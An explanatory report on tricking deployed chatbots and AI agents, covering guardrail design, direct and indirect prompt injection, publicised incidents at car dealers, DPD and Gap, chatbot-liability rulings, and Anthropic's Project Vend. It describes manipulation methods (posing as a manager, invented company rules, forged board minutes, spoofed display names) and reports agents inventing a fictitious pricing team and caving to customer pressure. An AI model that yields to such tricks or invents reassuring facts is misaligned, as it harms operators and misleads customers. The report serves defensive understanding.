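# How users trick deployed chatbots and AI agents into forbidden actions: reported cases, disclosure and the limits of guardrails

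## How companies restrict their chatbots and agents, and what it means to trick one

Companies use chatbots to answer customers and staff. Increasingly, these chatbots can also take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a booking, sending an email or paying out a refund. Each one runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text before it. The company that deploys the chatbot, called its operator, sets rules about what it may discuss and do.

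Tricking a chatbot means getting something from it that the operator's rules forbid or that the user has no right to obtain. The result may be an embarrassing reply, another customer's data or a payment. The harm depends largely on what the operator has connected the model to.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The model usually comes from a large developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the operator supplies the rest. This includes the system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before the user's messages that sets out the chatbot's role, tone and limits. The model stores nothing between replies, so the surrounding program resends the conversation history with every new message. Many programs also search the operator's documents for passages relevant to the question, such as the returns policy, and add them to the text sent to the model.

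Tools turn a chatbot into an agent. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model calls by producing text in a fixed format. The program then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, the tools and the instructions as an agent's three core components. Tools can fetch data, take actions or pass work to another agent. The model keeps calling tools and receiving results until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

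### One refund request, from message to money

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a chatbot or agent within its rules. Most deployments have several, at different points. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, never refunds more than the customer paid, and requires a staff member to approve any refund above $100. On day 45, a customer asks for a $180 refund on a coffee machine and falsely claims that someone at the shop has already promised an exception.

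An input filter checks the message first. It may combine crude rules, such as a length limit and a list of blocked phrases, with a classifier, a second model that flags off-topic or hostile messages. A polite complaint about a coffee machine passes. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, the main agent by default starts work while the filter is still running, and the program stops the agent if the filter flags the message. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that operators can instead make the agent wait until the filter has finished.

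The program then combines the system prompt, the history, the returns policy, the order record and the customer's message, and sends them to the model. The system prompt contains the 30-day rule, and the model has been trained to put the operator's instructions above a customer's. These two guardrails work together, and the agent usually declines. But suppose the story about the promised exception leads the model to output a call to the refund tool for $180.

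A permission check should run between that call and the payment. This is ordinary program code that decides whether an action is allowed, whatever the model's output. If the shop's programmers put the 30-day rule into this code, the refund fails regardless of the customer's story. If they wrote the rule only in the system prompt, the code may confirm that the order exists and that $180 is not more than the customer paid, and let the call through.

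The amount exceeds $100, so the tool does not run until a person approves it. A reviewer who looks at the order record will catch the false promise, but one who sees only the agent's summary of the case may miss it. Finally, an output filter checks the reply to the customer, for instance for other people's personal data. It can stop a leak in the text but cannot reverse a refund that has already gone out.

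| Guardrail | What it acts on | What the outcome rests on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's next output | The model's judgement |
| Training | The model's next output | The model's judgement |
| Input filter | The user's message | Code for fixed rules; a second model's judgement for classifiers |
| Permission check | The proposed action | Code |
| Human confirmation | The proposed action | Code forces the pause; a person decides |
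| Output filter | The finished reply | Code, a second model, or both |

Microsoft (2025) makes the same distinction in describing its own defences, which it divides into probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system includes a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that reliably detecting planted instructions by deterministic means remains an open research problem.

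Restrictions enforced by code are not always strong. A list of blocked phrases is deterministic but weak, because there are endless ways to word the same request. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, since the agent needed only the commands on it. The strength of a restriction in code depends on whether it tests the action itself against the right rule.

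Guardrails can also miss actions because of where they run. When one agent hands work to another, OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final reply. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that performs the action.

### Instructions and outside text in one stream

A language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence includes both the shop's rule and the customer's story. Markers label who wrote each part, but the markers are also tokens. They influence the model's output but don't fully determine it.

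Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it can never treat the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token to predict. The essay instead compares the model to a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges gets to act for them. Unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed, language models are "inherently confusable" in the essay's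 view, and an operator who cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job.

Developers have tried to train models to prioritise instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The system message, from the model's maker, ranks first, followed by the developer message, from the operator, then the user's message, and last any text that a tool returns. The rule starts with all possible replies and works down the ranking, keeping only those that also satisfy each level's instructions. If no reply would be left, it ignores the conflicting instructions and moves on. Under this rule, a shop's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, since that breaks no higher rule, but should refuse a refund above the shop's limit.

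Training makes a model likely to follow this policy but does not guarantee it. After extra training on such conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini reached the maximum score on a fixed internal set of injection tests for agents. Against human testers who adapted their attempts, it followed the higher-ranked instructions in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before the training, so roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. The figure does not show how often ordinary customers would succeed, because the testers were trying hard to break the model, and GPT-5-Mini is small and no longer recent. The gap between the fixed and human tests is more informative, because an attacker can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

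Ranking instructions also doesn't solve the problem of users who lie. The customer with the coffee machine lied but gave no instruction that conflicted with the shop's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretext and pressure. Detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and filters that sort inputs into hostile and harmless usually miss the well-developed ones. OpenAI therefore treats a support agent much as a company treats a new clerk. The company expects customers to mislead the clerk sometimes, and separate systems cap what the clerk can refund. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

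### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user writes a message that makes the model set aside the operator's instructions, and the operator is usually the one harmed. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later read, such as an email, a form or a web page, and never needs to talk to the chatbot. The model follows these instructions as if they were legitimate. For example, a supplier could hide instructions in an invoice, and a shop's agent could obey them when an employee asks for a summary. The employee might not notice, despite having done nothing wrong.

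The indirect kind is more dangerous in that the agent often works with the victim's own access. Microsoft lists two main consequences: exfiltration, in which private data reaches someone with no right to it, and unintended actions under the user's name, such as sending colleagues a fraudulent link from a trusted address. One proposed remedy is to lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights. David C credits this idea to an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

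Making models ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the whole problem, because some of those instructions are legitimate, as Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Devil is in the Context*. A document might tell its reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent asked for a summary should treat that sentence as content to report, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should treat it as a legitimate command. Whether the sentence is an attack depends only on the user's request and the operator's policy.

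Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a day after Riley Goodside published examples of a translation prompt that a user's text could override. Within the week, people were overriding the instructions of a recruitment startup's Twitter bot in the same way. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues published a paper on using indirect attacks to compromise working applications. SC Media reported that in one early demonstration, researchers made Microsoft's Bing chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize.

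The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses it only for text from third parties, not for the user's own messages. Ho, writing for Microsoft in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, calls direct attacks, those in the user's own messages, jailbreaks. The US standards agency NIST instead classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification.

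### Two faults that look similar

A jailbreak, in the narrower and more useful sense, gets a model to write text that its rules forbid, such as abuse or dangerous advice. If a customer gets the shop's agent to insult the shop, the operator has an embarrassing screenshot to explain, but no money has moved and no record has changed. The same wording may produce either forbidden text or a forbidden action, which is probably why people mix the terms up. The two problems need different fixes, such as a language filter for insults and a permission check for refunds.

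A model can also produce plausible but false statements without being tricked. For example, it may tell an honest customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when no such policy exists. OWASP lists this as "misinformation" among its ten main risks for language model applications, and recommends tying answers to authoritative, current sources. It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish such an error from a trick, because only the full conversation shows whether a customer pushed the chatbot to make a generous offer.

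### How flaws become public

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone obtain data or cause actions they have no right to. Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has such a security impact, so a planted sentence that only changes the tone of a summary does not qualify. Coordinated disclosure means telling the company first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, under rules the company sets. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each listed software flaw its own number. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

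Much of the public record depends on these channels, and it contains fewer incidents than the problem's reputation would suggest. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of LLM risks and again in the 2026 edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026). Yet according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would look much the same if practitioners overrated the threat. Expert opinion and incident data match more closely on "excessive agency", which means giving agents more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires. It rose from sixth place to third.

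## Shop and delivery chatbots talked into offers and insults

Customers made several of the best-known chatbot failures public by posting screenshots. In December 2023 a California car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for one dollar. A month later a British parcel firm's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem mocking the firm. These early bots could do little except write text, but operators have since connected models to systems that let them do much more. Some agents can hand over goods, and an incident with Meta's support assistant involved 20,225 Instagram accounts.

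### A Chevrolet for one dollar

Chevrolet of Watsonville ran a chatbot on its website to help car shoppers. A startup called Fullpath had built it on OpenAI's ChatGPT and, Futurism reported, supplied such bots to hundreds of dealerships. In December 2023 a visitor named Chris White noticed that the bot would answer questions unrelated to cars, and posted its replies on Mastodon. Other people shared them and began experimenting with the bot. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* describes one screenshot in which the bot helps program fluid-flow equations, and a long chat in which it appears to recommend a Ford pickup.

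Two users then got the bot to agree to lower prices. On December 17, Chris Bakke posted an exchange in which it accepted one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and called this a "legally binding offer". Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and, according to The Decoder, brought a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a luxury resort. Bakke's post became famous, but Fraser's is arguably more worrying because a discount of about 7% looks like ordinary haggling, while any employee would notice a one-dollar Tahoe.

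The bot was meant only to help car shoppers and could not complete a sale. Futurism noted that the one-dollar offer was not binding, and Gizmodo noted that the bot had done nothing irreversible. The guardrails that failed were the model's instructions and training, which depend on its judgement. No permission check was involved, because the bot never tried to do anything except reply.

Fullpath shut the bot down on the Watsonville site and released an update meant to identify and ban pranksters. It told The Autopian that people had made more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over the weekend, and that the bot "thwarted every attempt and never shared dealership data". The claim that it thwarted every attempt is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, unless Fullpath counted only attempts to extract data. Its chief executive said the logs showed that users kept trying "for hours" and that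 the bot resisted many of their attempts. Fullpath did not say how many attempts produced a forbidden reply, so the attack success rate can't be calculated.

### DPD's chatbot turns on DPD

The parcel firm DPD used a chatbot alongside human staff to answer customers' questions. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a pianist and conductor in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel and couldn't get a customer service phone number from the bot. He asked it for a poem about bad chatbot service instead, and it wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD (Cyprus Mail, *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue*, 2024). *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the bot also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". When Beauchamp asked it to swear, it first replied that it was barred from cursing,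 then did so.

This took very little trickery. The model could repeat the rule against swearing, so the rule was presumably in its instructions or training, but nothing later in the system blocked the reply. A crude output filter would have caught the swear word but probably not the poem, which insulted DPD in polite language. The poem also complained that the bot could not track parcels, but that is not evidence of what the bot could do, because the model was writing mockery on request.

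Beauchamp posted the exchange on X on January 18, and it had more than 25,000 likes by the time TechInformed covered it. DPD confirmed that the exchange came from its chatbot. The company said it had used an AI element in the chat successfully for several years, blamed an error after a system update, and disabled that element immediately. It did not explain what the update had changed. The chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday. Beauchamp told the broadcaster ITV he knew only that someone had sent his parcel back.

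### What a screenshot can prove

A genuine screenshot shows that a chatbot produced a certain reply once, but not how many attempts came before, what the user typed above the visible part, or whether anything happened afterwards. Screenshots are also easy to fake.

Reporters tried to check the Chevrolet story by repeating it. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* found that Fullpath's bots refused every question that wasn't about cars, and it could not definitively prove the original claims. Its reporter asked another Chevrolet dealer's bot for a new electric Blazer at one dollar, and the bot refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a similar failed attempt, although the bots did suggest a Land Rover as a good alternative to the Ford. These attempts are weak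 evidence about how the Watsonville bot behaved that weekend, because Fullpath had changed its software in the meantime. They do suggest that visitors could not get the one-dollar deal from just any dealer.

The evidence for the DPD exchange is better than for the Chevrolet one because DPD confirmed it. Fullpath gave the Chevrolet screenshots some indirect support when it complained of pranksters making its bot "look silly" and did not call the images fakes. Only the conversation logs, which the operator and its supplier hold, could show how many tries each reply took.

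### Off-topic answers and a disputed discount

Chatbots built on more capable models can still be talked into embarrassing replies. Soon after the clothing retailer Gap launched a chatbot, users got it to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the chatbot, blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak the agents of more than a dozen clients. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's explanation that its abuse detection stopped every attempt except those on Gap's bot, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Sierra corrected the settings and the bot stayed online.

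Sierra is more specific than Fullpath and blames one client's setup, but it too is a supplier defending its product. It counts clients, so its account doesn't show how many attempts each bot withstood. Other bots had the problem too. In The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, a reporter got the website bots of two software companies, Glean and AutoRabit, to give advice on vodka for a party and on magic mushrooms.

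In March 2026 a LinkedIn post showed the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot answering coding questions, and Chipotle then restricted the bot. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) called this a minor embarrassment at most. It reserved the term "serious trust crisis" for failures involving prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice, which seems a sensible distinction.

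In a case from February 2026, the owner of a small British business reported that a customer had talked the company's website chatbot into a 25% discount and then, according to dev.ua, bargained the discount up to 80%. The chatbot was meant to help customers navigate the site and could record orders and contact details. Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the persuasion reportedly took an hour and ended with the bot generating a coupon code. The shop's ordering system did not accept the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments field. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

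If this happened as described, the restriction in code worked, because the discount existed only in the bot's text and the ordering software did not recognise it. But the only source is an anonymous Reddit post by the business owner, who was asking for legal advice, and that is weak evidence. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* covers another anonymous Reddit post, a supposed whistleblower's account of a delivery app, which drew 86,000 upvotes and turned out to be invented. No evidence has emerged that the discount story was invented, and it is mundane enough to be believable.

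### The BMW dealer's buy-back offer

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a dealership's chatbot had offered to buy a customer's car without being tricked into it. Zack Giacomelli, facing a large repair bill, wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, where he had bought it used. After he sent an online inquiry, "Quinn" texted him questions about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. Giacomelli, who did not know that Quinn was a chatbot, asked for C$28,000. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in that afternoon to settle it.

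Moments later a salesperson called to withdraw the offer. The dealer would pay at most C$20,000. After CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer and Giacomelli accepted. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the bot to treat the amount Giacomelli owed as the amount the dealership would pay, according to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026). BMW Toronto now leaves buy-back offers to human staff and will tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*.

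Giacomelli bargained, as people selling cars do. He didn't try to override the bot's instructions or lie to it, and the bot had already offered the mistaken figure when he asked for more. The missing guardrail was human confirmation, since a staff member checked the number only after Giacomelli had received it.

Whether the dealer had to pay is less clear. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the bot had set up a meeting to close the deal. UCDA's *IS AN AI CHATBOT AN OMVIC SALESPERSON?*, from an association of used-car dealers in Ontario, argues that there was none, because Giacomelli's request for more money rejected the original offer, the dealer then revoked that offer before he had accepted it, and Ontario law requires a written, signed contract in any case. The association has an interest in that answer. Its first two points also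 don't address the reply about C$28,000, which a court might read as the dealer accepting Giacomelli's own offer. The signature requirement is the stronger objection. No court had to decide the question, because the dealer gave way under publicity.

### Is a chatbot's promise binding?

A customer can argue that a chatbot's promise formed a contract that the company must honour, or that the chatbot gave false information and the company should compensate them for the resulting loss. In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted the second argument.

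After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot gave this wrong answer to an ordinary question, without any manipulation by Moffatt. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduced rate, which Air Canada refused.

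The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

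Moffatt's screenshot was stronger evidence than most, because Air Canada had already admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline also weakened its defence by relying on contract terms it did not produce and by telling the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) expect courts there to reason similarly, but they had found no reported South African case by October 2026.

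A German court has since reached a compatible result under unfair competition law. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors who perform beauty treatments, because its chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, held the company responsible, and prohibited the false claims. The ruling, which CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) dates to May 12, was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. It concerned misleading advertising, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can commit its operator to a price.

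The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled that a chatbot's promise of compensation was not binding. A user named Liang had asked an AI platform about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if its answer was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the court found AI cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent, and that the developer had done enough by warning users of possible errors.

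The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with Moffatt less than it appears to. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's fares to a customer, who had good reason to believe it. Liang was using a general-purpose chatbot, and its offer had nothing to do with any product on sale. Still, the statement that AI cannot express intent is broad, and if a court applied it to a shop's bot, promises like Quinn's would be very hard to enforce as contracts.

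### The customer who knows better

Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Someone who spends an hour pushing a bot towards an absurd price can hardly claim the same. Hinojosa argues that businesses should answer for their bots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a company is bound if its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe its agent may make the deal. A branded, official customer service chat could create that belief. The argument works well for Giacomelli. It is much weaker for the British customer, who had watched the discount grow under pressure and then seen the ordering system fail to accept the code. It fails for the one-dollar Tahoe because no reasonable buyer would think the dealer had authorised the price.

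UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, addresses this problem in a model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country adopts it. Under the model law, a company cannot disown its system's action merely because the outcome was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on the action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Bakke would not get his car under this test. Fraser's discount is a harder case because the price was plausible, but he had posed as a manager to get it and could hardly claim he believed the dealer had approved it.

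California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they can still present evidence of "comparative fault", which could include the customer's own conduct.

A company might also bring a claim against a user who manipulates its chatbot. After the Chipotle posts, developers connected the chain's bot to a coding tool to use the model for free, until Chipotle blocked them. Lawyers interviewed for Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* thought a charge under the main US computer crime law highly unlikely, since the bot was free and open to the public. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared the developers' use of the bot to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. A claim for breach of the website's terms seemed more plausible, though damages would be hard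 to quantify. Publishing instructions for others raised the legal risk.

These arguments are all by analogy, since no court appears to have ruled on a case in which a customer knowingly manipulated a shop's chatbot into making an offer. By June 2026, DLA Piper had not found a US decision even on the simpler question in Moffatt.

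## AI shopkeepers persuaded by their customers

The dealership chatbot that accepted one dollar for a Chevrolet could not hand over the car. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent could complete a sale at an absurd price. The agent ran a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and haggling with customers. Anthropic ran a second phase later that year and lent a similar machine to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. In 2026 its partner in the project opened a full shop and a café. Customers of the early machines persuaded the agents to give them discounts and free goods and to buy some very odd items, mostly by telling them convincing stories.

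### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Anthropic's June 2025 report on the first phase, *Project Vend*, describes a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. Its system prompt instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and stated that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

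Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also write emails to wholesalers and to Andon's staff, who restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Andon acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and no real email went out. Claudius decided by itself what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers.

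The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube light-heartedly, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research and bought a lot of the metal to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

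Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with pressure. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

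Claudius was much firmer about dangerous requests, and refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. This is probably because developers train models specifically to refuse such requests, but don't train general assistants to treat a generous discount as wrong.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic published a second report, also titled *Project Vend*, in December 2025. The agent had newer models and better tools, and the business had grown to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The improvement came from the changes below, since Anthropic had not trained a special shopkeeping model or added new defences against manipulation.

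| Change | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Better general ability | Better sourcing, pricing and sales with honest customers |
| Required research before any quote | Realistic prices and delivery times | Higher prices and longer waits; among the most effective changes |
| Purchase cost always visible in the stock list | Fewer sales below cost | No separate figure |
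| Payment links | Customers pay before the agent orders | No separate figure |
| A second agent for custom merchandise | Clear division of work | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| A supervising "CEO" agent | Pressure to make money | Fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |

The required research is the most instructive of these. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions told it to check both with its research tools first. Code did not enforce this instruction, but following it gave Claudius an actual supplier's price to weigh against the customer's enthusiasm before it answered.

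The effect of each change is hard to tell because Anthropic kept altering the set-up throughout, without clearly separating the phases. It credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, but adds that colleagues had begun to tire of asking for them, so some of the apparent resistance came from fewer people trying.

### Seymour Cash, the supervising agent

The supervisor, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, set Claudius sales targets and received its reports in a private Slack channel. It told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference by about $64.

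After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. When Claudius asked for permission to treat customers leniently, Cash refused more than a hundred times but agreed about eight times as often. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its CEO.

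Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared its blind spots. Neither objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described how the supervision weakened. Cash would first insist on margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would allow an exception, and after enough of these exchanges the two agreed about everything. Petersson guesses that both models were still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of talking to each other crowded out their instructions.

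Cash also got most of its information about customers from Claudius, which had already accepted their stories. A supervisor that ran on a different model and had its own access to the purchase records might do better, but Project Vend did not test one.

Even a firm supervisor can intervene too late. Backlund recalled that Cash had more recently ordered Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and finished the purchase before reading the message. A permission check would have blocked the payment.

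### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025 the Journal agreed to host a vending machine, and the test lasted three weeks. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen, no sensors and no locks. Stern stocked it by hand and recorded what was inside. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 each on its own.

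The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but followed them less strictly after Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then invented a company rule and told the AI that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero.

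It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The PlayStation was supposedly for marketing. A console costs far more than $80, so the spending limit should have required a person to approve it. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

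After a week Anthropic installed the newer set-up, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to these papers, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which resisted briefly and then accepted it, and everything was free again.

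Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent lost track of its goals more easily because conversation had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, said this model also had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's users get. A crowded context may explain why the rules became less effective over weeks, but not why two agents accepted a customer's PDF as proof of a board decision.

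Both giveaways depended on a price change. A permission check that refused any price below cost, unless a person at Andon approved it, would have stopped them. The second-phase shop already recorded what it had paid for each item. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund said that an ordinary deterministic program could do the basic job of running a vending machine, and that a capable agent was for doing it very well.

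### Why a helpful model gives way

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines at AI and related companies, calls all of its agents "very sycophantic". They gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Both Anthropic and Andon attribute this to training. Developers train chatbots to satisfy the person they are talking to, but a shopkeeper often has to disappoint that person to meet a profit target.

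Appeals to fairness exploit this directly. Once one customer has a discount, refusing the next looks arbitrary, and the model has a sympathetic reason to say yes. Discounts spread this way in Project Vend. Models can also say false things to reassure people. Asked by Petersson who made sure that prices were fair to outsiders, one of Andon's agents invented a pricing team of four people and, when pressed, gave their names.

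Claimed authority works because a model usually can't check who is speaking. Petersson told Latent Space that during a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one person convinced Claudius that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, which added about 164,000 votes. An Anthropic employee then turned the vote into an election for the job itself, and Claudius declared a human colleague CEO. Petersson remembers the winner resigning the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control. Barry's invented rule at the Journal exploited the model's caution, since an assistant trained to respect policies will tend to take a warning about a violation seriously, even if the warning is false.

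A more practical version of the same trick exploited a fault in the ordinary software linking Andon's agents to Slack, which showed the agents only a user's display name. Some people copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. The software could have prevented the confusion by passing along each user's unique account number.

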